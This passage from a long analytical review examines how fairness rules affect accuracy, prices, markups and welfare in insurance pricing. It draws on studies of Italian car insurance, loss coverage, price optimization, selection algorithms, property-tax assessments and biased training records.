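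Cosconati, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Competing under Information Heterogeneity*, found this kind of sorting in Italian car liability insurance. They studied 124,428 policies that new customers in the province of Rome bought between 2013 and 2021. The data follow drivers from one insurer to the next, so the researchers could estimate each driver's risk from several years of claims and check how closely each insurer's premiums matched it. They then used a model of the market to estimate how precise each insurer's risk ratings were. The typical error was 50% to 55% larger at the two least precise insurers than at the most precise one. Insurers with less precise ratings tended to have riskier customers, with a correlation of 0.78.

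The less precise insurers stayed in business, partly because they tended to spend less on serving each customer. An insurer that prices less accurately than its competitors therefore needs some other advantage, or customers who rarely switch. Huang's *When algorithms set your premium* reports research that found a similar pattern among home insurers in wildfire-prone areas, where sophisticated insurers picked the safest homes and left the riskier ones to their competitors.

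### When the rule binds every insurer

If both insurers in the example must charge a single price, both charge €220, so nobody can save money by switching. Each insurer keeps its original customers and earns €20,000. The competitive loss disappears, although the prices are as inaccurate as before.

This result holds only if everyone keeps buying. Suppose cover is voluntary, all the high-risk customers stay, and one in 500 low-risk customers drops cover for each euro the price rises above €120. At €220, a fifth of them leave. The average cost of the remaining customers rises to €211, so the insurers raise the price to €231, and a few more leave. The price settles at about €233, with 775 of the original 1,000 low-risk customers still insured. They pay €113 more than before, and the other 225 have no cover. The insurers' combined profit falls by 11% because they have fewer customers.

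Italian drivers must buy liability cover, so this cannot happen in the market that Cosconati and colleagues studied. They simulated a privacy rule that limits every insurer to the least precise risk rating in the market. The average premium fell from €461 to €442, because insurers with better ratings lost their advantage and had to compete harder on price. The riskier half of customers gained €42 each on average, while the safer half lost €3. The published percentage changes in customer benefit depend on an arbitrary zero point, so the amounts in euros are more meaningful. Average profit, which includes the future value of new customers, fell by 1.8%. Insurers with the most precise ratings lost the most, and those with the least precise ratings did best.

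The simulation is only a partial guide to the effects of fairness rules, because it adds random noise to every insurer's ratings, whereas a fairness rule typically raises or lowers prices for particular groups. But it shows that when a whole market loses accuracy, the average premium can fall, which a test of one insurer's model could not reveal.

### When adverse selection covers more losses

Textbooks such as *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) present adverse selection as a danger for insurers that do not price by risk. In *Insurance and adverse selection* (2017), the actuary Guy Thomas argues that a moderate amount of adverse selection can be good for society. He judges pricing rules by *loss coverage*, the share of a population's expected losses that insurance pays for.

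His example has ten people who could buy life insurance, say for €100,000 each. Eight have a 1% chance of dying during the year, and two have a 4% chance. With premiums of €1,000 and €4,000, half of each group buys. The buyers' expected claims are then €8,000, out of expected losses of €16,000 for all ten people, so loss coverage is 50%.

Now suppose a ban on risk-based prices leads to a single premium of €3,000, and one low-risk person and both high-risk people buy at that price. Only three people have cover instead of five, but expected claims rise to €9,000 and loss coverage to 56%. The ban has caused adverse selection, yet insurance pays for more of the population's losses. Hao, Macdonald and colleagues (2018), in *Insurance loss coverage and demand elasticities*, add a worse case, in which only one high-risk person still buys and loss coverage falls to 25%.

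The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. In *When is utilitarian welfare higher under insurance risk pooling?*, Chatterjee, Macdonald and colleagues (2021) show that if elasticity is constant and the same for both groups, a single price raises total welfare if and only if elasticity is below 1. Loss coverage ranks pricing rules in the same order as welfare in this case, so the same condition determines whether a single price raises loss coverage.

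To see the condition at work, keep the same proportions of low and high risks in a larger population, and suppose that half of each group would buy at a premium equal to its own expected cost. At any other premium π, the share of a group that buys is

½ × (expected cost/π)^ε,

where ε is the elasticity. The single price is the one at which insurers break even.

| | Premium | Low risks insured | High risks insured | All people insured | Loss coverage |
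|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices by risk | €1,000 / €4,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Single price, elasticity 0.5 | €2,000 | 35% | 71% | 42% | 53% |
| Single price, elasticity 1 | €2,500 | 20% | 80% | 32% | 50% |
| Single price, elasticity 1.5 | €3,000 | 10% | 77% | 23% | 43% |

At a demand elasticity of 1, each group spends the same total on premiums whatever the price. Insurers that break even pay out what they collect, so insured losses don't change either. Below 1, low-risk people as a group spend more after their price rises, and this increase exceeds the fall in spending by high-risk people, so insured losses rise. Above 1, total spending and insured losses fall.

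A fairness rule that only narrows price differences has a smaller effect. Chatterjee, Hao and colleagues (2024) study such limits in *Can price collars increase insurance loss coverage?* If elasticity is 0.5 and the high-risk premium is capped at twice the low-risk one, the premiums in this example become about €1,414 and €2,828. Loss coverage then rises to just under 51%, which is a quarter of the gain from a single price.

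It is unclear how often real markets meet the condition. The 2021 paper cites evidence that elasticities may often be below 1, but calls that evidence limited. Little is known about how the elasticities of low and high risks compare, and if they differ, a single threshold of 1 no longer settles the question. The paper also assumes that insurers offer only full cover and compete only on price, whereas the British annuity study showed how much a choice of contracts can change a rule's effect.

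The argument applies only where a substantial share of high-risk people go without insurance when prices follow risk. That is plausible for life insurance, which only 57% of US households have, according to an industry figure in the 2021 paper. The argument doesn't apply to compulsory car insurance, where everyone already has cover. In the voluntary version of the two-insurer example, all the high-risk customers were insured from the start, so a single price could only reduce loss coverage, which fell from 100% to 94%.

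Loss coverage also counts losses rather than people. With an elasticity of 0.5, a single price increases the share of losses insured but reduces the share of people insured from 50% to 42%. A family that gives up its policy because of the higher price gets nothing if the parent dies, and the parent's low risk does not make that loss any smaller.

### From predicted costs to the prices people pay

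So far, each insurer has added the same €20 to every policy. Many insurers instead use *price optimization*, which also takes into account how customers respond to price. The insurer predicts a customer's claim cost c, estimates the probability Q(p) that the customer will buy at price p, and chooses the price with the highest expected profit:

(p − c) × Q(p)

Huang and Shimao (2026), in *Welfare implications of fair and accountable insurance pricing*, modelled this whole process using two French car insurance datasets, with sex as the protected attribute. Claims records do not show which quotes people turned down, so demand has to be estimated from other data. An early version of the paper simulated customers by combining French claims data with demand models that economists had estimated for other insurance markets.

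Fei Huang presented results from this line of research at a workshop in June 2026. A drop of less than 1% in prediction accuracy could lower an insurer's profit by 3% to over 4%, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework*. Some customers gained and others lost, even when the average effect looked small.

This can happen even without a competitor. Suppose a customer costs the insurer €200 on average, and the probability of buying falls steadily from 100% at a price of €200 to zero at €400. The best price is €300, which gives a 50% chance of earning €100, or an expected profit of €50. If the insurer overestimates the cost by €40, it charges €320, the probability of a sale drops to 40%, and expected profit falls to €48. If it underestimates the cost by €40, it charges €280 and sells more often but earns less per sale, and expected profit is again €48. Either mistake reduces expected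 profit by 4%, but if claims are €2,000 each, the same mistake raises RMSE by only 0.2%.

The effect on customers is much less even. Consumer surplus is the most a customer would have paid minus the price, or zero if they do not buy. It averages €25 per quote at the best price, €16 when the insurer overestimates the cost and €36 when it underestimates it. If both mistakes are equally common, the average is €26, so customers as a whole gain slightly, but those the insurer overcharges lose over a third of their surplus.

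These percentages depend heavily on the assumed demand. If the probability of buying fell to zero at €300 instead of €400, the same €40 mistake would reduce profit by 16%. Huang's 3% to over 4% is therefore good evidence that a small loss of accuracy can matter commercially, but an insurer with different customers should not expect the same figure.

Huang writes in *The Price of Loyalty* that the effects of regulation in the study with Shimao were weaker in more competitive markets. This is probably because insurers with strong competitors have less room to charge above cost, which leaves less for a rule to change. But the two-insurer example shows that competition can strengthen a rule's effects when the rule applies to only one of the competing insurers.

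### Equal prices and unequal markups

The *markup*, which is the price minus the expected claim cost, can differ between groups even when the cost model satisfies a fairness rule. For instance, price optimization gives a higher markup to a group that is less likely to shop around.

Suppose women cost an insurer €200 on average and pay €260, while men cost €280 and pay €320. Women pay less but have a higher markup, €60 compared with €40 for men. A rule that sets everyone's price at €290 closes the price gap but widens the markup gap from €20 to €80, because women's markup rises to €90 and men's falls to €10.

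Huang and Shimao found the same pattern in the French data, where making prices equal widened the markup gap. Their accountability constraints, another type of rule they tested, narrowed the markup gap but reduced profit. Huang concludes that insurers and regulators must choose between fair premiums and fair markups. For group averages, this follows from arithmetic:

gap in prices = gap in expected costs + gap in markups

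If expected costs differ between two groups, prices and markups cannot both be equal. This is the earlier conflict between demographic parity and calibration within groups, with profit added. Equal prices can widen or narrow the markup gap. If men's markup had been €100 higher than women's before the rule, equal prices would have left women's markup €80 higher, a slightly smaller gap. The French result therefore depends on which sex had the higher markup before the rule, which in turn depends on the demand model.

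Regulators can also restrict price optimization itself. About 20 US states have done so for personal insurance since 2015, according to *The Price of Loyalty*. In 2022, the United Kingdom banned the narrower practice of charging renewing customers more than new ones for equivalent cover. In the early version of their work, Huang and Shimao found that a ban on price optimization reduced both profit and customers' welfare when there was only one insurer, but could benefit both sexes under competition.

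Banning price differences unrelated to risk could also lower or raise insurers' profits. Thomas argues that these differences probably raise the industry's profits if every insurer charges the same groups more, and lower them if different insurers target different groups.

### Comparing fairness with welfare

Huang proposes that researchers compare fairness with *welfare*, meaning how much better or worse off customers and insurers are, rather than with accuracy. An insurer using the Fair Pricing Playbook, a free framework launched at the June workshop, defines a fairness criterion, builds a model that meets it, measures the effects on customers and its own profit, and then audits the prices it charges.

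The Italian simulations suggest that accuracy is a poor measure of welfare. Customers gained €92 on average when Cosconati and colleagues gave every insurer perfect knowledge of each driver's expected cost, and €19 when every insurer had the least precise ratings. Both changes helped the average customer because they removed some insurers' advantage over others. With perfect knowledge, however, the safer half of customers gained €631 each, while the riskier half lost €447 each.

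Measuring welfare requires much more information than measuring accuracy. Researchers need to know how people respond to prices, including uninsured people, who do not appear in claims data, and they have to decide how competitors would react. Errors in these estimates can undermine a fairness rule. In *Learning Fair Demand Models* (2026), estimated demand differed from true demand, so a rule meant to bring different groups' purchases closer together barely changed what they bought. The same paper found that a mild rule on prices could raise profit, consumer surplus and total welfare at once. The profit gain probably arose because the rule offset some of the estimation errors, since a rule cannot raise the profit of a single seller that already knows its customers' demand exactly.

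Analysts must also decide how to add up gains and losses. Consumer surplus measures benefit by what people are willing to pay, so a poor person who badly needs cover may count for less than a rich person who hardly needs it. Pantin's defence of risk-based prices relies on this measure. Chatterjee and colleagues' 2021 paper avoids the effect of income by putting everyone's utility on the same scale, from 0 after an uninsured loss to 1 with no loss, but this gives equal weight to people whose losses may affect their lives very differently.

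Huang is right that accuracy alone cannot show who gains and who loses from a fairness rule. But accuracy is the easiest part of the analysis to check. Researchers can compare predicted costs with next year's claims, whereas they do not observe the most that each customer would have paid. They should therefore report the cost model's excess error alongside any welfare estimate, and give results under several assumptions about demand and competition.

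## What machine-learning experiments outside insurance found

Some of the best-known evidence that fairness constraints reduce accuracy only slightly comes from outside insurance. Most of it concerns choosing people, for example for a social programme, or predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The reported losses range from almost nothing to about 16 percentage points of accuracy, and much of this variation may come from how researchers set up the comparison. A 2026 study of property taxes is closer to insurance because its models predict amounts of money.

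### Choosing a fixed number of people

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four tasks in which an organisation could help only a limited number of people or cases. A model ranked every person or case by risk, and the organisation would work down the list until it reached its limit.

| What the model predicted | Places | Share with the outcome | Groups compared by |
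|---|---|---|---|
| Jail within a year, for people with a history of mental health needs (Kansas) | 500 | 12% | Ethnicity |
| A safety violation in rented housing (California) | 500 | 43% | Neighbourhood income |
| Dropping out of school (El Salvador) | 10,000 | 25% | Age relative to school grade |
| Failure of a teacher's crowdfunding request (United States) | 1,000 | 24% | School poverty |

The researchers measured accuracy by *precision*, the share of selected people who turned out to have the outcome. Their fairness rule was equal *recall*, which meant that, of the people who had the outcome, the list should include the same share in every group. To achieve this, they gave each group its own cutoff, moving down each group's ranking until recall was equal and the list was full. They set the number of places for each group using data from one period and tested the result on a later period.

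Before the correction, recall in the jail task was 50% higher for white people than for others, and the disparity among students reached 250%. The correction removed most of these disparities, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any task. The changes were not statistically significant, but each task had only five to ten test periods, so their small size is better evidence that the correction had little effect on precision. Results for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the jail data, varied more from period to period.

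The loss is small because the correction only swaps people near the cutoff, who have similar risks. Suppose an organisation removes 40 people with a 45% risk from a list of 500 and adds 40 people with a 42% risk from another group. On average, the list will contain 1.2 fewer people with the outcome, so precision falls by about a quarter of a percentage point.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. They expect larger losses where a programme has places for many more people, or where a model predicts much less well for one group than for another. In the jail task, precision held up at every list length they tried, so their data do not show where the losses would begin.

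*An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021), a follow-up on the same four tasks, compared separate cutoffs with other corrections. Only the methods with separate cutoffs consistently removed the disparities without an appreciable loss of precision. Choosing a fairer model from those already trained usually reduced precision a lot.

Deleting the protected attribute, as many insurers must do, had inconsistent effects. It reduced the disparity somewhat in the school and crowdfunding tasks, with a moderate loss of precision in the school task. It made no difference in the housing task and slightly increased the disparity in the jail task. The method that worked best requires an organisation to treat people with the same risk score differently based on their group.

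### A hospital programme and the choice of what to predict

US law can forbid a policy that harms one group more than another if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same legitimate purpose. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, developed a statistical test for whether such an alternative exists. They applied it to an algorithm that a hospital used to enrol the 3% of patients with the highest risk scores in a care programme.

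The data covered 43,202 white and 5,582 Black patients. The researchers fitted a new model on half of the data and tested on the other half whether it was both fairer and more accurate. They repeated this on seven random splits so the result would not depend on one lucky split. They measured accuracy by how many chronic illnesses the enrolled patients had in the following year. If enrolled Black patients had more illnesses than enrolled white patients, that suggests Black patients had to be sicker to be enrolled.

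Across the seven splits, the Black patients enrolled under the new model had an average of 7.6 illnesses, up from 6.5, and the white patients had 7.4, up from 5.1. The gap between the two groups fell from 1.4 illnesses to about 0.25. Allowing for chance, Auerbach and colleagues concluded that the hospital could cut the gap by at least 64% without losing accuracy for either group.

The hospital's algorithm predicted health costs, whereas the new model predicted illness. When Auerbach and colleagues measured accuracy by enrolled patients' expected health costs, they could no longer show that a fairer algorithm would be at least as accurate. They caution that a negative result may only mean that the search missed a better algorithm. Expected cost is still the measure closest to insurance. A hospital may decide that it should predict illness instead, but a health insurer has to predict costs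 to set its premiums because it pays them.

### Correcting the most accurate model

Separate cutoffs are a form of *post-processing*, which changes a model's output after training. Many researchers assumed that more elaborate methods would lose less accuracy. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested this with 11,000 models on 11 evaluation tasks, using equalized odds as the fairness rule. Most of the tasks used US census survey data to predict outcomes such as income, employment and health insurance coverage.

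Cruz and Hardt found two faults in earlier comparisons of fairness methods. Researchers had often required post-processing to achieve exact equality between groups while allowing other methods to leave a gap. They had also compared methods built on different models, so one method could appear fairer only because its underlying model was better. Cruz and Hardt therefore calculated the best cutoffs for every permitted gap. They also "unprocessed" each fair model by choosing new cutoffs for accuracy alone, which showed how accurate its underlying scores were.

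Post-processing the single most accurate model matched or beat every other method at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. Enforcing equalized odds, which requires equal error rates, still reduced accuracy, and the more elaborate methods did not make that loss any smaller than post-processing did.

The results also depended on which groups were compared. On the income data, the most accurate model had a gap in error rates of 0.38 with four ethnic groups but 0.16 with the two largest. With two groups, the gap was below 0.01 in two of the five census tasks before any correction. Any fairness method would appear to reduce accuracy very little on those two tasks, because there was almost no gap to correct.

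Some fairness methods were more accurate on new data than ordinary boosted trees. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computing may be one reason, since one of these methods took about ten times as long to train. Their results depend on scores being close to the best possible. Such scores are plausible for large tables of data like those insurers use.

Ordinary engineering choices, such as how to fill in missing values or whether to duplicate records from small classes, can also affect fairness. Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Fairness-Aware Practices in ML*, tested eight such techniques on five datasets. Fairness improved significantly on German credit data but not on US income data. They used only one type of model and one protected attribute per dataset, so the results are too narrow to show which technique would help an insurer.

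### Why one correction cost 1 point of accuracy and another cost 16

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied one post-processing tool in eight evaluations, two of which used the same data. The main rule was demographic parity, which here means the model predicts "yes" for the same share of every group. The clearest reduction came when models used data on 18,692 law students to predict who would pass the bar exam.

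| Model | Parity gap before | Parity gap after | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.329 | 0.010 | 0.148 |
| Random forest | 0.336 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Boosted trees | 0.342 | 0.014 | 0.159 |

Logistic regression is a GLM for yes-or-no outcomes, and a random forest averages many decision trees. All three models cut the gap by 96 to 97%, but two of them lost about 15 times as much accuracy as the third.

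Narla warns that these losses reflect both the fairness rule and a change in the accuracy target. The original models used the standard cutoff of 50%, which suits ordinary accuracy. The correction chose cutoffs that maximise *balanced accuracy*, the average of the shares of actual "yes" cases and actual "no" cases that the model gets right. Changing the target can reduce ordinary accuracy even without a fairness rule.

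Suppose 900 of 1,000 students pass. A model that predicts a pass for everyone is 90% accurate, but its balanced accuracy is 50%. A stricter cutoff might correctly identify 70 of the 100 students who fail and 720 of the 900 who pass. Balanced accuracy would then rise to 75%, while ordinary accuracy would fall by 11 percentage points to 79%, even without a fairness constraint.

The figures of 0.148 and 0.159 do not isolate the effect of the parity rule, because Narla did not include a model that maximised balanced accuracy without it. The random forest's loss may also have been small because the tool chose its cutoffs on the training records. Random forests can fit those records almost perfectly, so the new target may have changed few predictions.

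On COMPAS and on Folktables, a collection of US census data, the loss of accuracy was 0.035 or less. But the correction also narrowed the parity gap less there, by 19% to 74% among groups with at least 30 people in the test data, depending on the dataset and the model. Because the correction was only partial, these results are not evidence that full parity would reduce accuracy only slightly.

Narla's results for Lending Club, an online lender, show how a fairness ratio can be misleading. Before the correction, boosted trees predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Afterward the rates were almost equal, but only because the predicted default rate had risen from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, when the actual rate was 20%. In insurance, this would be like closing a price gap by charging everyone twice their expected cost. A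 requirement that total premiums match total claims would prevent that.

### Property taxes

US counties tax homes in proportion to their assessed value, an official estimate of what each home would sell for. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, compared assessed values with sale prices for 26 million homes sold between 2018 and 2023 in 2,844 of the country's 3,007 counties. They measured accuracy mainly by the mean absolute percentage error, which is the average gap between assessed value and sale price as a percentage of the sale price.

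They judged fairness by whether owners of cheap and expensive homes pay tax on the same share of their home's value. A tax is *regressive* if owners of cheap homes pay on a larger share. The study's main measure is the price-related differential:

PRD = average of (A/S) ÷ (average A / average S)

Here A is a home's assessed value and S is its sale price. A proportional tax has a PRD of 1, and a PRD above 1 indicates a regressive tax. By another of the study's measures, 98% of counties had regressive assessments.

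Lack of information alone can make a tax regressive. Suppose half the homes in a county are worth $100,000 and half $300,000, but the assessor cannot tell them apart and values them all at $200,000. Owners of cheap homes pay twice what they should, and owners of expensive homes pay a third less than they should. The average percentage error is 67% and the price-related differential (PRD) is 1.33.

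Now the assessor gets neighbourhood data that classify each home correctly four times out of five. Homes classified as cheap are worth $140,000 on average and the others $260,000, so the assessor uses those values. The average percentage error falls to 43% and the PRD to 1.21. Accuracy and fairness both improve because the assessor can tell homes apart better.

Smith and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In one, they built two simulated assessment models for each of 2,059 counties, using a form of linear regression that drops unhelpful variables. The sparse model used the date of sale and three characteristics of each property, such as floor area, construction quality and year of construction. The rich model added between one and twelve more characteristics, depending on the county. They trained both models on earlier sales and tested them on sales from the most recent year. The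 two models differed by a statistically significant amount in both accuracy and fairness in 908 counties, and the rich model was better on both measures in 907 of these.

The other experiment started from the assessments that counties already use, because a sparse model is easy to improve on. For each county, a random forest predicted sale prices from the official assessment and the date of sale. A second random forest also used census data on the neighbourhood, including education, age, income and unemployment, but not ethnicity. Smith and colleagues left out 17 states that limit how fast assessments may rise, because those limits make assessments less accurate regardless of the model used.

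Both measures improved significantly in only 229 of the remaining 1,619 counties. In nine others, the changes were also significant, but one measure improved while the other worsened. In the other 1,381, at least one measure did not change significantly.

Smith and colleagues looked more closely at ten counties drawn at random from those with significant changes. The census data reduced the average percentage error in all ten, by between 0.4 and 4.8 percentage points. The PRD fell by between 0.003 and 0.050 in nine counties and rose by 0.003 in Queens County, New York. Homes that sell may differ from those that do not, so the researchers also reweighted the sales to represent all homes. This made three of the ten accuracy gains statistically insignificant, and one of those became a small loss.

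### Why accuracy and fairness improved together

The result depends on what fairness means here. Write a for the logarithm of a home's assessed value and s for the logarithm of its sale price. Another measure of regressivity in the study, the log coefficient, is

β = Cov(a, s)/Var(s) − 1.

It is zero for a proportional tax and negative for a regressive one. Suppose the assessments are calibrated on this scale, so that homes with the same a have an average s equal to a. Then Cov(a, s) equals Var(a), and the mean squared error equals Var(s) − Var(a). Substituting both into the formula gives

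β = −(mean squared error)/Var(s).

Among calibrated assessments, a smaller error always means a less regressive tax. The price-related differential (PRD) is similarly linked to accuracy, because calibrated assessments always have a PRD above 1 unless they are perfect. So the near-total agreement between accuracy and fairness is partly built into the measures. The gains still matter to owners of cheap homes, who stop paying part of their richer neighbours' tax.

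Real assessments may not be calibrated, so a trade-off is possible. Smith and colleagues prove that if two models have the same average prediction on the log scale, the more accurate one can be more regressive only if its predictions have lower variance and the difference in variance is larger than the difference in mean squared error.

In Cook County, Illinois, owners of homes in the top fifth by sale price appealed their property-tax assessments four times as often as those in the bottom fifth. Successful appeals usually lower the assessment, which can make assessments more accurate overall but shift the tax towards owners of cheap homes. An insurer would create the same problem if it corrected overcharges only for customers who complained, and one group complained more than others.

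In insurance terms, Smith and colleagues tested something close to actuarial fairness, without requiring two groups to pay the same. They also compared their models with weak alternatives. In a 2019 survey, only 16% of assessors' offices used automated models based on regression. Smith and colleagues accept that trade-offs may be more common where assessments are already close to the best possible. An insurer with a well-fitted GLM or boosted trees probably has less room for easy gains.

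The census data also lowered average assessments in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were Black, and tended to raise them elsewhere. These are neighbourhood averages, so they do not show what happened to individual Black owners. In the Federal Trade Commission's study of car insurance, by contrast, credit scores raised the average predicted cost for African Americans. Better information moves charges towards the recorded value or cost, so it lowers them for a group that was paying too much by that standard and raises them for a group that was paying too little.

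### Equal distributions of predicted amounts

Other experiments impose demographic parity on predicted amounts, which is closer to a rule on premiums. In simulations with two groups, *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) found that removing almost half of the gap between the groups added about a quarter as much squared error as full parity did. This agrees with the earlier formula for partial correction.

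A regulator could also require parity only at certain amounts, as *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) proposes. For example, it could require that the same share of each group pay less than €500, but let the distribution of prices above and below that level differ between groups. The paper measures the loss in accuracy as the square root of the excess error. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026) extends parity methods to Poisson regression, a standard model for claim counts. These methods suit insurance better than cutoffs do, but simulations and general benchmark data cannot show how much accuracy an insurer would lose.

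### From selecting people to setting prices

| | Selection tasks | Property-tax study | Insurance pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model produces | A list of fixed length | A value for every home | A price for every customer |
| Fairness rule | Equal recall | Tax in proportion to value | Equal prices, or no proxy effect |
| What changes | Places near the cutoff | The data behind every value | Potentially every price |
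| Group membership in the decision | Needed for separate cutoffs | Not used | Often illegal |

The simple postcode example shows how much the task matters. Suppose the insurer has 20,000 customers and gives free car alarms to 1,000 of the highest-risk ones. All the alarms go to South, where 2% of cars are stolen each year. If the insurer picks customers there at random, about 200 alarms go to group A and 800 to group B. The alarms reach 3.3% of the cars that thieves would target in group A and 8.9% of those in group B. Giving 400 alarms to group A and 600 to group B makes these shares, known as recall, equal. Every alarm still goes to a car with a 2% risk, so precision does not fall.

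With 10,000 alarms, the insurer could cover every car in South, where it expects 200 thefts. Equal recall would require moving about 2,860 of those alarms from group B's cars in South to group A's cars in North, where the risk is only 1%. The alarms would then reach about 171 cars that thieves would target, 14% fewer than before. Rodolfa and colleagues expect this kind of loss when a programme has many places.

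Pricing covers every customer. In the same portfolio, equal average premiums for the two groups would produce a root excess error of at least €30, or 20% of the average premium, even if the insurer could use ethnicity in its quotes. If it could price only by postcode, the figure would rise to €50. The selection studies are therefore not evidence that equal prices would reduce accuracy by only a percentage point.

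The rules also differ in what they equalise. Equal recall lets an organisation select more people from the group with more need. If 100 people in one group and 200 in another will have the outcome, a list with 30% recall in each group includes 30 of those 100 people and 60 of those 200. Demographic parity in prices does not allow for differences in need between groups.

The selection results apply best when insurers choose a small number of cases, such as which claims to investigate for fraud or which homes to inspect. An insurer would still need to know each customer's group and have the legal right to use that information.

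Cruz and Hardt advise starting with the most accurate model, and the barycentre method in pricing similarly starts from the best-estimate prices. Like separate cutoffs, this method uses the protected attribute in the decision, so many insurers cannot adopt it.

Where fairness means matching charges to costs, the property-tax study supports collecting better information, such as asking about garages in the garage case. But its fairness measures would work badly for premiums because they compare each charge with an actual outcome. A sale price is a fairly good guide to a home's value, while one year's claims are a very poor guide to a customer's risk. If a regulator calculated β for the simple postcode case, using amounts instead of logarithms, β would be −0.998 for the most accurate prices and −1 for a flat price. Both would look extremely regressive because nearly all customers pay a premium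 and have no theft that year.

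## When the trade-off disappears: biased records and equally good models

The experiments described so far judged accuracy by recorded outcomes, such as paid claims or jail stays. If those records are biased against a group, a model can score well by copying the bias, and a fairness rule that appears to reduce accuracy may bring predictions closer to the truth. A fairness rule may also require no loss of accuracy if another model predicts equally well and treats groups more alike, or if better data can replace a proxy.

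### When the records are biased

The argument from biased records has three premises:

1. The recorded outcomes make one group look worse than it is.
2. Researchers test accuracy on records with the same bias.
3. The true outcomes come close to satisfying the fairness rule.

If records exaggerate a group's losses but its true losses are still much higher than other groups', equal prices may be further from the true losses than prices based on the biased records.

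Blum and Stangl (2019) prove a version of the argument for yes-or-no decisions in *Recovering from Biased Data*. They assume the best possible classifier selects the same share of both groups and is wrong equally often in each. They then bias the records of group B, the disadvantaged group, by removing some positive cases at random and mislabeling others as negative. The fairness rule is *equal opportunity*, another name for the equal recall required in the selection studies.

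Suppose a lender wants to select people who will repay a loan. Among 100 members of group B whom the best classifier would accept, 80 would repay and 20 would not. The records omit 40 of the 80 repayers and wrongly list 16 of the other 40 as defaulters. The lender therefore sees 24 repayers and 36 defaulters, and the model that fits these records best rejects all of them.

Equal opportunity prevents this, because a model that rejects everyone in group B must also reject everyone in group A. If group A is three times as large, the best classifier would accept 300 of its members, of whom 240 repay and 60 default. Rejecting everybody avoids 12 recorded errors in group B but adds 180 in group A. The most accurate model that obeys the rule therefore accepts the right people in both groups. In general, the rule prevents this mistake if

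(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0.

Here r is group B's share of the population and η is the best classifier's error rate. β₊ and β₋ are the shares of group B's positive and negative cases that stay in the records, and ν is the share of the remaining positives that are mislabeled in the records. A similar condition rules out accepting everyone. Both conditions hold for any amount of bias of this kind if group B makes up at most a third of the population and the best classifier is wrong less than a quarter of the time. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, prove that the conditions are both necessary and sufficient.

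Other fairness rules work less often. Equalized odds recovers the best classifier when positive cases are missing, but not when they are mislabelled. Blum and Stangl find that demographic parity fails when cases are missing, because the best classifier selects a smaller share of the people left in group B's records. Demographic parity can work when cases are mislabelled, although Blum and Stangl reject it there too. Mislabelling leaves the same people in the data, so the best classifier still selects equal shares, and Sharma and Deshpande derive conditions under which demographic parity succeeds. A regulator would therefore need to know how the records are biased before choosing a rule.

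The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a model that can use or infer group membership. US lenders are generally not allowed to use separate models for different groups, according to Fallah and colleagues. A more basic problem for premiums is that the theorem only recovers which side of a cutoff each person belongs on, not how high their risk is.

### An example with over-recorded losses

The general idea does apply to prices. Suppose half of each group lives in North and half in South, and the true expected cost is €100 for everyone in North and €200 for everyone in South. The records overstate group B's losses by 20%. The last two columns show the square root of the excess error, measured against the average costs in the records and against the true ones.

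| Prices | Group A, North / South | Group B, North / South | Error against records | Error against true costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True expected costs | €100 / €200 | €100 / €200 | €22 | €0 |
| Best estimate from the records | €100 / €200 | €120 / €240 | €0 | €22 |
| Same prices for both groups | €110 / €220 | €110 / €220 | €16 | €16 |

The correct prices have the largest error when measured against the biased records. Charging both groups the same price appears to add an error of €16, but it reduces the true error from €22 to €16. Everybody still pays 10% too much, because the equal price spreads group B's false losses over both groups. Correcting the records would be better.

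Equal prices improve accuracy only if enough of the recorded cost gap between groups is false. Suppose two equally large groups have a recorded gap of g and a true gap of t, and the insurer has the overall price level right. Prices based on the records get the gap wrong by g − t, and equal prices get it wrong by t, so equal prices are more accurate if t is less than g/2, meaning that more than half of the recorded gap is false. If the records show a gap of €60, equal prices improve accuracy when the true gap is €20 but reduce it when the true gap is €40.

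Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, found the same pattern in simulations. In one experiment they took the COMPAS data, treated recorded reoffending as the truth, and resampled the data so that both groups reoffended equally often. They then added bias to the outcomes and trained several classifiers. Fairness sometimes reduced accuracy when they measured it on the biased outcomes, but on the original outcomes the fairer classifiers were more accurate, and their advantage grew with the amount of bias. When they left the real group difference in the data, fairness reduced accuracy at low levels of bias and improved it only at high levels.

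Wick and colleagues also tested a skewed training sample, in which positive cases from one group were too rare. Two of the fair classifiers overcorrected and disadvantaged the other group. Enforcing fairness on a skewed sample can therefore create a new error.

Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, tried to remove the bias from real data. They approximate a world in which the protected attribute has no effect on the outcome, directly or through other characteristics. To do this, they change people's characteristics and outcomes while broadly preserving each person's rank within their group. They applied two methods to 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin, where lenders had approved 68% of white applicants and 49% of Black applicants. The gap in predicted approvals fell from 19 percentage points to about 1, while AUC barely changed,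 from 0.716 to 0.712 or 0.713, depending on the method.

This is weak evidence that fairness does not reduce predictive accuracy. The later AUCs measure how well the models predict outcomes the methods had already altered, so they do not show that the altered outcomes are true. Leininger and colleagues justify the change by assuming that group differences come entirely from past discrimination and biased data collection. That may be a reasonable moral position on mortgage approvals, which are lenders' own decisions, but an insurer that altered its claims records in this way would still have to pay the original claims.

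### Whether paid claims are biased

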